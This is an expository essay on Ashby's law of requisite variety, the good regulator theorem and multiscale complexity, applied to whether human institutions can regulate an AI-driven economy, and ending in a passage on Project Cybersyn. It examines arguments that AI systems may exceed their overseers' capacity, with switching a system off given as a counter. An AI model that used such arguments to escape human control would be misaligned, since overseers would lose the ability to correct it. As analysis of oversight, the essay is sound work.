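# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the human regulation of AI-driven systems

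## What the law says and how it is proved

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping some quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances. Under the theorem, a regulator with few distinct responses can narrow the range of outcomes only so far, however well it chooses among them. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, published it in the 1950s as a contribution to cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Ashby (1956) wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* mainly for biologists and assumed only elementary algebra, but he also listed the human economic system, along with the cerebral cortex and the ant-hill, among the things too complex for the older methods of science. The theorem now bears on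 whether human institutions can regulate an economy run largely by AI systems, or whether only regulators that themselves rely on AI could do it.

### The terms, in a heated room

Suppose somebody wants to keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. The temperature is the *essential variable*, the quantity that must stay within set limits for regulation to succeed. A *disturbance* is anything that would push the temperature out of this range if nobody responded, such as a cold night, an open window, a dozen guests or the oven. The *regulator* is whatever chooses the responses, which here could be a thermostat wired to a heater or a person turning the dial. The *outcome table* is the set of facts, such as the thickness of the walls and the power of the heater, that determines which temperature follows from each pair of disturbance and response. The regulator cannot change this table, which Ashby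 called "the hard external world".

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states or actions in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. A heater with eight settings has a variety of eight, or 3 bits. The collection a, a, b, c, a, c, b, b has eight members but a variety of three (about 1.58 bits), because repeats don't count. Variety also depends on which states the observer can distinguish, so someone who can tell only whether the heater is on or off would give it a variety of two.

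Ashby counts outcomes because a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variable, so the variety that still gets through measures how well the regulator works. For example, a buyer comparing the day's temperature records of two water-baths that went through similar disturbances will choose the bath whose record reveals nothing about what happened to it.

### The proof

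Ashby reduces regulation to a game between two players, D for the disturbance and R for the regulator. D picks a row of a table, then R sees the row and picks a column. The letter in the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. R tries to get as few different letters as possible over many rounds, ideally just one.

Some tables make this too easy. If a column holds the same letter all the way down, R can play that column for ever without looking at what D does. Ashby sets such tables aside and keeps only those in which no letter occurs twice in the same column. In these, whenever D changes its move, R must change too or accept a different outcome. (Nearly everything that people get wrong about the law comes from forgetting this restriction.) Here is a table of the permitted kind, with six disturbances and two responses:

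| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | d | a |
| 3 | b | e |
| 4 | e | b |
| 5 | c | f |
| 6 | f | c |

If R always plays α, all six letters turn up. If R plays α against the odd rows and β against the even ones, only a, b and c turn up. R cannot reduce the outcomes to two letters. Each letter occurs at most once in each of the two columns, so two letters can cover at most four of D's six rows. The minimum is therefore three letters, which is the number of rows divided by the number of columns.

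The same argument works for any number of disturbances and responses. With r disturbances and c responses, each letter covers at most c rows, so R needs at least r/c letters to cover them all, which is the law. Ashby proves this by going down the table row by row. To keep getting the first letter, R must choose a new column in each row. After c rows, R has used every column and must accept a different letter.

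The result gives a lower bound on the number of outcomes, and R may not reach it. If the β column held the letters g to l instead, no letter would occur in both columns, and R could not get below six outcomes even though it still had two responses. Even if R keeps the set of outcomes small, they may all be bad. Ashby defines the acceptable outcomes as a subset of all the outcomes, and R succeeds only when the outcome is in that subset. Enough variety is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

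Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Write V_D for the variety of the disturbances in bits, V_R for that of the responses and V_O for that of the outcomes. Then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

In the table above, 2.58 bits of disturbance less 1 bit of response leaves 1.58 bits, which is three outcomes. Suppose instead that the disturbances carry 10 bits (1,024 possibilities) and the regulator must hold the outcomes to 2 bits (four possibilities). It then needs at least 8 bits of response, or 256 distinct responses. With only 128, it cannot get the outcomes below eight, however well it chooses. Ashby wrote that "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D".

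### The same law in terms of information

Counting gives a disturbance that happens daily the same weight as one that happens once a century. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in communication theory, weights each possibility by how often it occurs. Six equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 2.58 bits. If one of them occurs half the time and the other five are equally likely, the entropy falls to about 2.16 bits.

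Ashby proved the law again in this form. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbances, the responses and the essential variable, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The restriction on columns becomes the condition that, with the response held fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). The rest is bookkeeping. One can write the joint entropy of D and R in two ways, so

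H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint entropy of R and E. A joint entropy never exceeds the sum of its parts, H(R) + H(E). Putting the two ends together gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The middle term, H(R|D), is new. It is zero when the regulator answers each disturbance in one definite way, and it grows as the response becomes more random. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* treats it as a separate requirement, in that a regulator needs a stock of actions and must also know which one fits. Suppose R chooses between α and β in the table above by tossing a coin. R still uses both responses, so H(R) is 1 bit, but H(R|D) is also 1 bit, and the two cancel. All six letters turn up equally often, as if R had done nothing. Only the difference H(R) − H(R|D) counts towards regulation, and *Towards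 Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) identifies it as the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, which is the number of bits that the response carries about what happened.

Ashby's law closely resembles Shannon's theorem 10, which limits the noise that can be removed from a message to the amount of information that an extra correction channel can carry. The theorem becomes Ashby's law if the noise is a disturbance, the correction channel is a regulator, and the message is constant. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, recalled noticing the connection only after finding the law in work on biological regulation.

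Because of this kinship, one can test a regulator as one would test a cable, by measuring how many bits get through. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence arrives through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's 10 million. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could not match the enemy's variety, because he can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. An agency that reads reports and issues orders has the same two channels, and either one can limit its ability to regulate.

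The entropy form is less suited to regulating against disasters because it describes averages over long runs of repeated, independent trials. Girolami and colleagues note that living and social systems often do not behave like that, and that one-off events require Ashby's plain count instead. A crisis that comes once in fifty years adds almost nothing to H(D), so a regulator with no response to it could look nearly perfect on the entropy measure until it happened.

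### What a bit of information buys

Some forty years after Ashby, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd arrived at a bound of the same family from the side of control theory, and theirs also covers the easy tables that Ashby threw out. They separate two kinds of control. In open-loop control the controller acts without looking at the state of the system. In closed-loop control it measures first and lets the measurement decide the action. Their result, in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, is that each bit of information the controller gathers can reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the controller could have managed blind. In symbols,

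ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with measurement, ΔH_open is the largest reduction available without it, and I(X;C) is the information that the controller C has about the state X.

The smallest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller does not read the switch, it cannot reduce the uncertainty, because the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 after a flip. Reading the switch gives the controller one bit of information, which lets it remove one bit of uncertainty by flipping the switch when it reads 1, so the switch always ends at 0. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, then make the sensor unreliable. If it misreads one time in ten, the reading carries only about 0.53 bits, and about 0.47 bits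 of uncertainty remain in the final state. If the controller instead has an action that sets the switch to 0 from either position, it does not need to read the switch.

They also tested the bound on a system that generates disorder by itself, the logistic map, a one-line equation whose successive values vary chaotically. Tiny differences in such a system grow at every step, so a controller has to keep gathering information just to stop uncertainty from growing, and one that acts without measuring only adds disturbance. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, with a sensor that could place the value only within an interval of a given width, the controller never confined the system more tightly than the bound allows. For the most unstable of the four targets, the limit was an interval about 1.7 times as wide as the sensor's. The information a regulator needs therefore depends partly on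 how fast the regulated system generates new uncertainty, which can't be found by counting the system's parts.

### When the bound bites and when it does not

Ashby's game has three conditions: R sees D's move, R replies before the outcome is settled, and no outcome repeats within a column. These serve different purposes, but accounts of the law tend not to distinguish them.

The first two determine whether a regulator can achieve the best result the law allows. Ashby's examples of poor sight are a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen and a railway signalman in fog, who knows there is fog but not where the trains are. A stuck rudder is an example of impaired action. Speed matters too. A mouse must react to the approaching cat and reach its hole before the claws strike, which is possible only if R works faster than the process that turns disturbance into outcome. Ashby's economic example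 is a port that learns by cable, before the ship arrives, that a perishable cargo is on its way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a related distinction between a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) and its effective variety (what it will do), and applies the law to effective variety. A heating system with ample power that responds too slowly to a blizzard has the intrinsic variety but not the effective variety.

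The third condition holds up the floor itself. Drop it, and a regulator can do better than V_D − V_R, sometimes enormously better. Ashby worked this out too. If a letter may occur up to k times in a column, each letter can cover k times as many rows, and the floor drops to

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

In the extreme case, k equals the number of disturbances, and one column has the same outcome in every row. The response for that column is a *blanket response*, one action that gives an acceptable outcome whatever the disturbance. One of Ashby's exercises comes close to this case. Its table has five disturbances and four responses, the target is a, and one column reads a, a, a, a, b. If D never plays the fifth row, R should play that column every time and no longer needs to watch D. Touchette and Lloyd give a throttle and a hand brake as examples of control without information. A halt in trading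 works on the same principle, since an exchange can order it without first working out why prices are falling.

Blanket responses have a drawback when there is more than one thing to protect. A hand brake keeps the car from hitting anything, but it also stops the car from travelling. In Ashby's scheme the essential variable can have several components, each with its own limits, and a column that is uniformly good on one component may be uniformly bad on another. Blanket responses therefore escape the bound most cleanly where the regulator can tolerate giving up everything except safety for a while.

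Passive buffering reduces disturbances without needing a different response to each one. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to the same negligible disturbance of the tissue underneath, with a fencer who wears no armour and so needs enough variety to read and parry each of the opponent's thrusts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, treats buffering as a constant K subtracted from the floor, and gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. With these two actions it finds food and avoids poisons in an environment of many different dangers and opportunities, without identifying any of them. It keeps moving until conditions improve, then slows down.

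### Why correcting errors is never perfect

A thermostat does not fit Ashby's game, because it gets information about a disturbance only through the temperature. It cannot detect that someone is about to put a cold flask into the water-bath, and reacts only once the water has begun to cool. Ashby called this *error-controlled regulation*, in which the regulator detects a disturbance only by the harm it has begun to do. The body does the same when it makes more red blood cells at high altitude, because it is responding to the shortage of oxygen and not to the decision to climb.

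Such a regulator can never be perfect, and the proof is short when the column condition holds. The regulator's response is a fixed function of the outcome. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, they would draw the same response, and that outcome would occur twice in one column, which the condition forbids. Different disturbances must therefore lead to different outcomes, so the regulator removes no variety.

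Ashby also gives a simpler reason. The regulator gets its information through the essential variable, so the better it holds that variable still, the less information it receives. If it held the variable perfectly still, it would receive none.

Yet error-controlled regulators such as thermostats work, because harm usually comes in degrees. A land animal passes through many stages of thirst before it dies, and drinking partway through still saves its life. The regulator uses information from the small errors that get through to prevent large ones. Error control therefore works well where damage builds up gradually and the regulator is quick in comparison, but poorly where the first sign of trouble is already a catastrophe. A public authority that learns about a danger from the resulting losses is an error-controlled regulator.

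### The slogan and its correction

The law is usually quoted as a slogan. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives a strong version, that the controller of a complex system must be at least as complex as the system. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary gives a milder one, that the regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances that reach the system through its inputs. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) gives both slogan and theorem. It states that a stable regulator's output must have at least the variety of the regulated system's input, and then gives the minimum variety of outcomes as V_D − V_R or zero, whichever is larger. The formula implies the slogan only if the regulator must hold the outcome to a single value. If several values are acceptable, a regulator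 with less variety than the disturbances can keep the outcome among them.

The law concerns the variety that would reach the essential variable if the regulator did nothing, less the variety that can be tolerated there. The strong version instead counts all of the system's internal states, though a system may have many that never threaten anything anyone cares about. Suppose 1,024 disturbances are possible, the table sends at most 16 of them to the same outcome under any one response, and four outcomes are acceptable. Each response can then deal with at most 64 disturbances, so the regulator needs at least 16 responses (4 bits), rather than the 1,024 (10 bits) that the strong version requires.

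In an example of Ashby's, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two bottles, the gin and the sherry, are enough for all three guests, because sherry suits both men. The whisky gives the butler a third response but suits none of them. The slogan's other failing is that a regulator can have as many responses as there are disturbances and still fail, if the responses are the wrong ones or it does not know when to use them. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) accounts for these conditions by writing the law with four separate terms, for the variety of disturbances, the variety of actions, missing knowledge and buffering, of which the slogan includes only the first two.

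Constraint and scale also reduce the requirement in practice. A constraint is a regularity that makes the real variety of disturbances smaller than a count of the parts suggests. For a regulator, a thousand traders who all sell on the same signal are much closer to one trader than to a thousand. On scale, *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) objects that in Ashby's examples every disturbance needs its own specific reply, whereas a regulator that can act on a large scale can work from a coarse description of large-scale events. The operators of a flood barrier need to know the height of the tide but can ignore the individual waves. Similarly, Ashby's general is hopelessly outmatched only if every one of those 10 million bits calls for a different order. Ashby's advice to regulators too small for their task starts from such reductions in the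 requirement.

All these corrections reduce the variety the regulator needs, but not to zero. The regulator must supply at least what remains or accept worse outcomes.

### Tautology or theorem

Since so much depends on how one fills in the table, the law may not be informative. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that it is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". Dewhurst also argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may overlook good designs for controllers, but accepted that supplying variety is one of several strategies and suits certain situations.

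Ashby had already conceded the first half of this. He wrote in the 1956 book that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns which arrangements of letters a rectangular table can hold, and no new device could overthrow it, just as none could change the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Ashby also called the law trite in simple cases, such as that of a press photographer who needs a camera with at least twenty settings to photograph twenty subjects at different distances and in different light. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page last updated in 2025, agrees that it is "a very simple theorem of information theory" and credits it with "truly profound consequences".

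These positions are closer than they sound. Being a tautology in Dewhurst's sense is not a flaw, since every theorem is one and people can still fail to see what follows from their own premises. The general with ten signallers, for example, may well believe that an eleventh would solve the problem. But the complaint about missed designs is valid. The apparent counterexamples, such as the tortoise and the bacterium, are cases where outcomes repeat within a column, so the simple form of the theorem never applied. A designer who has learnt only the slogan will keep adding responses even when a shell would need fewer resources.

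The law's weak point is its assumption about how to count disturbances. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) observes that the law depends heavily on this assumption, and that real applications succeed or fail with it. If one counts two events as separate disturbances only when they need separate responses, the law holds by construction. If one counts every distinguishable event, the law may not hold in its simple form.

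Ashby applied the law to the common claim that Hitler had total control over Germany, and wrote that this control amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". His conclusion is hard to fault as a limit on how many separate decisions one person can make, but much shakier as a limit on what a dictator can bring about. A single order can have the same effect on millions of people in different circumstances, and then the column is full of repeated outcomes. Ashby did add that the future would have to test the claim, and that its chief virtue was being exact. Arguments that use the law against human control of AI have the same gap. It is easy to show that the AI system has more possible behaviours than its overseers have responses, but the argument also has to show that those behaviours lead to different outcomes under every response the overseers have, including switching the system off.

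## What a regulator can do when its capacity is too small

The last two chapters of Ashby's 1956 book are about regulators much smaller than what they regulate, such as an ecologist fighting an infection across a large ecosystem or an economist trying to prevent a slump. He thought people were too quick to blame size itself. A large system is usually hard to regulate because each extra part can start in an unknown state and let in outside influences, both of which add to the variety of the disturbances.

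If a regulator's capacity cannot grow, the law sets an absolute limit on what it can achieve, and rearranging the regulator internally does not change that limit. An ecologist, for example, can concentrate on viruses or on bacteria, but cannot do more of everything. Ashby compared this limit to one in statistics. Statisticians used to assume that someone cleverer could always extract more information from the same data, until Ronald Fisher showed that there is a maximum. Their duty then was to get close to it, and Ashby gave regulators the same duty.

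### Lower standards, bigger regulators and constraints

The easiest option is to accept more outcomes. Ashby called this "somewhat trivial", but each doubling of the number of acceptable outcomes halves the number of responses the regulator needs. Whoever has to live with the extra outcomes is worse off.

A regulator can also increase its capacity by adding people. The book says little about this, but in the 1958 paper Ashby pointed out that a well-organised team has more capacity than one person, and gave a chess club as an example. How much a team gains depends on where the bottleneck is. If the general with ten signallers appointed ten deputies, one for each enemy division, they could dictate ten times as many orders as he could alone. But the signallers would bring in no more news than before, so the army would need more signallers too.

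Ashby argued that a regulator with fixed capacity and fixed standards can succeed only by discovering a constraint, meaning a regularity that reduces the variety of the disturbances. A first estimate of that variety tends to be too high because it treats the disturbances as independent, so a regulator that seemed too small may be large enough once the estimate is corrected. However, the regularity may not last. A supervisor who can cope with a thousand traders because they all sell on the same signal will no longer have enough capacity when they start using different ones.

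### Building a machine to do the regulating

Ashby examined repetition more closely than any other constraint. A cough reflex removes dust repeatedly over a lifetime, and a lifeboat goes out many times. He had to imagine an example of regulation that acts only once, an observatory preparing for a supernova.

He then considered disturbances that repeat. A water-bath can be disturbed by a draught that cools it, sunshine that warms it, or a cold object put into it. Suppose 400 of these disturbances arrive over a year, in no particular order. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 634 bits, and a person regulating the bath by hand has to produce an equally varied sequence of responses. But each kind of disturbance needs the same response every time, so a table with three rows, pairing each disturbance with one of three responses, covers the whole year. Only 27 such tables exist, so picking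 the right one takes less than 5 bits. Whoever wants the bath regulated can do the work personally or find a machine that follows the table.

Success over the year must be defined separately from success at each moment, because a year of mostly good moments is not necessarily a good year. Ashby noted that one win in three is a fine result for someone holding three lottery tickets, but one acquittal in three murder trials is not.

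Finding the machine also takes capacity. Ashby treated design as communication from the maker to the machine, and suggested imagining that the designer has to give all the instructions by telephone. The number of bits the designer must send depends on how many other machines might have resulted. In one of his exercises, a designer has to fix three electrical resistances. If each can take one of seven values, the choice takes 8.4 bits. If each can be any whole number of ohms from 10 to 100, it takes 19.5 bits. Making a regulator is therefore a form of regulation, since the maker has to prevent the wrong machines from being built, and the law of requisite variety applies to the maker as well.

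The maker can supply this selection in stages and share the work with others. In one of Ashby's examples, a car buyer rules out everything above £1,000 and lets his wife narrow the field to two models, and she then tosses a coin to choose between them. However they divide the work, their selections must add up to the total required. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so someone who has made a 2-bit selection and then a 3-bit selection still needs at least 0.7 bits.

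Selection in stages can also be much faster than testing options one at a time. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to hold about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing them one by one, at a million a second, would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. Asking which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, at one question a second, would take just over four minutes. This works only if the searcher can test whole groups at a time. For a machine with 50 settings of 25 values each, the parts must be separable enough to adjust one by one. Then 1,250 trials are enough to try every value of every setting, but if every part affects every other, there are 25⁵⁰ combinations to search. Ashby thought that most systems on Earth are separable to a large degree, and that regulation would otherwise be impossible.

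A regulator whose capacity is too small can use it to build a larger regulator. In one of Ashby's examples, a water-bath needs correcting up or down 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 one-bit choices. Suppose that building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection. By building one, a person who supplies only 1,000 bits gets 36,500 bits of regulation over the year. In another example, twenty men must keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot keep up by working the controls themselves, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and maintain 2,000 air-conditioners.

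### What the maker must still supply

None of this breaks Ashby's law. Ashby compared an amplifier of regulation to a crane, whose driver moves a lever while coal or oil provides the power to lift the load. The crane amplifies the power of the driver, who could not lift a locomotive without it, but its designer sees no amplification because the total power that comes out never exceeds the total that goes in.

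In the example of the 2,000 rooms, the extra regulation comes from the people who designed the air-conditioners and from the rooms themselves, since each machine measures the temperature in its own room and the information never passes through a mechanic. In Ashby's most extreme case, hundreds of fluctuations a second in the mains voltage disturb a man's apparatus. He orders a mains stabiliser from a catalogue that also offers a television set and a frequency changer. He contributes only a choice of one from three, or 1.58 bits, and the manufacturer supplies the rest of the regulation.

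The men and the air-conditioners together still have to match what the weather does to 2,000 rooms. The men themselves now have to handle breakdowns instead of the weather, and they succeed only while breakdowns are rarer or simpler than changes in the weather. If a heatwave stopped half the machines in one afternoon, twenty men would have a thousand rooms to deal with.

The maker must also know which machine is right. A buyer who can't tell a stabiliser from a frequency changer and orders at random will get the stabiliser one time in three, because a random choice contributes nothing to regulation, as in the entropy form of the law. People who make AI systems that act as regulators would likewise need to be able to tell good ones from bad.

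Ashby was optimistic about how far amplification could go. He argued that genes could never specify an adult brain in detail, but they build a brain that learns, and the environment supplies much of the missing detail. He asked whether people could deliberately do the same and form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He also suggested that solving a problem largely consists of selecting the right answer from the possible ones. If so, people could amplify intelligence too.

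### Control without understanding

A person can choose a machine without knowing how it works. The owner of a radio with three circuits can find the right switch position by listening. In 1958 Ashby made the general point that a system too complex to understand may still be controllable.

Ashby's 1956 book describes a method for a regulator that can distinguish only good from bad. The regulator keeps changing something while the signal is bad and stops when it turns good, so the system moves between states until it reaches an acceptable one and stays there. Ashby called this "hunt and stick". One of his examples is fly-paper, which reduces the number of flies in a room without predicting where any of them will go. The method is slow, and the regulator has to recognise bad states and survive the ones it meets during the search. A public authority using it would veto unacceptable results until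 the industry produced acceptable ones. This is plausible for misleading advertisements but would be reckless for nuclear reactors.

### The good regulator theorem

Twelve years later Ashby seemed to take the opposite view. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued from a theorem that a regulator must have a model of the system, which engineers had treated as optional. If so, human regulators of an AI-run economy would need a model of it, though how much they would need depends on what counts as a model.

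Conant and Ashby use an airport as their example. The system has states (the positions of aircraft, the fuel left in their tanks), each with a fixed probability. The regulator in the control tower responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if no other makes the entropy of the outcomes smaller. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators give only one response to each state, so the response is a function of the state. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

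The proof first shows that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in any one state must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could shift some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. The regulator therefore needs only one response in each state, and dropping the others makes its response a function of the state.

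This is a weak sense of "model". In the six-row table used earlier to prove the law, the best regulator plays α against odd rows and β against even ones. Its response is a function of the row, so it counts as a model, although it only distinguishes odd rows from even ones. A blanket response also counts, because a function can be constant, even though the response then reflects nothing about the row.

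Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called these unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that their paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. He considers the claim in Conant and Ashby's title false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from some information about them. He also objected that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, although the paper starts from a regulator that only receives information by some route. The post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) concluded that the main theorem is correct but trivial.

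Wentworth then worked out when a regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. Suppose information arrives in two batches, and the regulator has to decide what to remember from the first before it sees the second, using as little memory as possible. The second batch determines which decision the regulator faces, and the possible decisions are so varied that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. An optimal regulator must then store, in some encoding, exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the first batch, because with any less information it would get some decision wrong.

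These conditions distinguish between public regulators better than the original theorem does. A bank examiner who keeps files without knowing what the next crisis will involve comes close to meeting them. An official whose only decision is whether to halt trading does not come close, and can discard any information irrelevant to that decision.

Work since 2025 has mostly kept the intuition behind the good regulator theorem but replaced the theorem itself. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post of January 2025, extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge and to outcomes that depend partly on chance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) recasts the regulator and its world as two computer programs that exchange data. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) discusses the theorem's shortcomings and uses good regulation as a basis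 for world models, which are AI systems' internal representations of their surroundings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also discusses world models, and describes the theorem as inspiring but not immediately useful because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

The most thorough repair redefines what counts as a model. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated and robotic creatures, had produced many that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count an agent as a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in a certain set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. They prove that an outside observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates in response to what it senses. Another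 observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. The model may also be trivial, as in a device with a single internal state, whose one belief never changes. This is how Virgo and colleagues account for the creatures that seem to have no model.

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adopts this version because agents with limited senses and a memory violate the assumptions of the 1970 proof. The old reading is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026) objects to using the theorem as evidence that machines are conscious, because a thermostat would then count as conscious too, but it accepts that regulation requires an internal model. Conant and Ashby proved this only in their weak sense of "model". The theorem therefore gives little support to the argument that people must understand an AI-run economy before they can regulate it. They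 need to respond to the features that matter, and the number of those features depends on which outcomes they want to prevent.

### Capacity at every scale

A regulator's total capacity in bits can still overstate its ability to regulate. Thousands of local inspectors may have a large combined capacity but be unable to counter a threat that requires them all to act together. Ashby's law does not distinguish the capacity to act separately from the capacity to act together. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* proposed a version of the law in which larger changes in the environment require larger-scale responses.

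Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) turned this into a theorem in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*. They divide the regulating system into components of equal size and pair each one with the part of the environment it must handle. The system matches its environment if every component has a different state for each condition that requires a different response from it. They measure information at each scale. Information at scale 1 is everything needed to describe the whole system, while information at scale 5 is, roughly, what at least five components have in common. Under their multi-scale law, a system that matches its environment must have at least as much information as the environment at every scale.

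They also prove a sum rule. Added up over all scales, the system's information equals the total that its components would have if each were considered alone. Reorganising the components moves information between scales but cannot increase the sum. One of their examples is a hierarchy of seven people, a leader with two subordinates who have two subordinates each. If each person's behaviour carries 3 bits, the total is always 21, and the rule gives these figures for three ways of organising them:

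| Organisation | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at each scale from 2 to 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the leader | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| One bit from the leader, two decided alone | 15 | 1 | 21 |
| Everyone decides alone | 21 | 0 | 21 |

A team whose members all copy their leader can act together in eight ways, but it cannot handle seven unrelated local problems. A team whose members act independently can handle those problems but cannot act together. Fine local control and large coordinated action compete for the same capacity, a trade-off that *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018) describes as one between coordination and flexibility.

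In government, this becomes a question of which level should make each decision. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of a single national education policy, which cannot suit towns whose needs vary independently. Conversely, separate city rules would be ineffective for a corporation that operates in many cities. AI systems that serve customers across a country could pose both problems at once, because they could cause harms that differ from town to town and also share a fault that appears everywhere on the same day. If an agency of fixed size devotes more capacity to one of these problems, it has less for the other.

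Like Ashby's law, the theorem can prove that a regulator must fail, but not that it will succeed. It also assumes that each component's capacity is fixed. Giving every inspector better tools raises the total capacity, so an agency can improve on both sides of the trade-off.

### Three options, and what happens if nobody chooses

In *nice way and nasty way*, Dan Davies (2026) gives three options for a controller whose system has become too complex for it to handle. The controller can get smarter, make the system simpler, or give up trying to control it at that level of detail. Davies warns that getting smarter may be impossible. He identifies simplifying the system with industrialisation, although it sounds stupid. Giving up sounds unpalatable, but he thinks many people do it while claiming to get smarter, for instance when they hire professional managers and delegate to them.

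Two of these options are Ashby's, since getting smarter means enlarging the regulator and giving up detail means lowering the standard. Simplifying the system is an addition. Ashby's regulator, like an animal, has to look for constraints that already exist, whereas a government can create them by banning products, standardising contracts or slowing transactions down. Davies starts from the slogan that the controller must be at least as complex as the system, so he leaves out the best case, in which the regulator is already big enough because most of the system's complexity never threatens anything that matters.

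Davies adds that the controller may not get to choose, because its complexity and the system's will come into balance anyway. He quotes Stafford Beer, the management theorist who applied the law to Chile's economy, on the need to design for this "with minimum damage to people and to cost". Otherwise the balance comes about in what Davies calls the nasty way. This is historically plausible, since a financial crash does simplify a financial system, but it does not follow from the law. Under the law, an undersized regulator gets worse outcomes than it wants, possibly forever, but the system need not become simpler.

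The cases that follow fall under these options. A supervisor who acquires AI tools is trying to get smarter, one who limits the speed of trading simplifies the system, and one who regulates only a bank's total capital gives up on the detail. Delegation is harder to place. An authority that hands the details to a machine has amplified its capacity, as Ashby proposed, only if it can tell whether the machine is doing the job. Otherwise it has given up control of those details, perhaps without noticing.

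## Project Cybersyn: a government applies the law to an economy, 1971 to 1973

By the end of 1971 the government of Chile had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other private companies, and its officials were struggling to keep track of them. Salvador Allende, who had become president in November 1970, wanted to nationalise the main industries in an orderly, legal way. But workers seized some factories against his wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state expropriated in his first year had been on its list for nationalisation. The historian Eden Medina describes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) how the government put its own managers, or interventors, into these firms and divided the posts equally among the coalition parties, whether or not each party had enough competent people.

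In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in the state development agency, CORFO, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer had worked in the steel industry and founded management cybernetics, which applies cybernetics to running organisations. He reached Santiago in November and explained his plan to Allende, who insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". The team later named the system Project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy".

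### Beer's viable system model

Ashby's law was a founding principle of Beer's work, and he sometimes put it almost as crudely as the slogan. In a passage that Medina quotes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), he wrote that simple controls fail because they "have insufficient variety to cope with the variety in the environment". Beer's design allowed headquarters to be simpler than Chilean industry as a whole, although this passage, read literally, would require it to be just as complicated. He treated each factory as a black box, whose inner workings headquarters did not need to understand, and left it to absorb most disturbances by itself.

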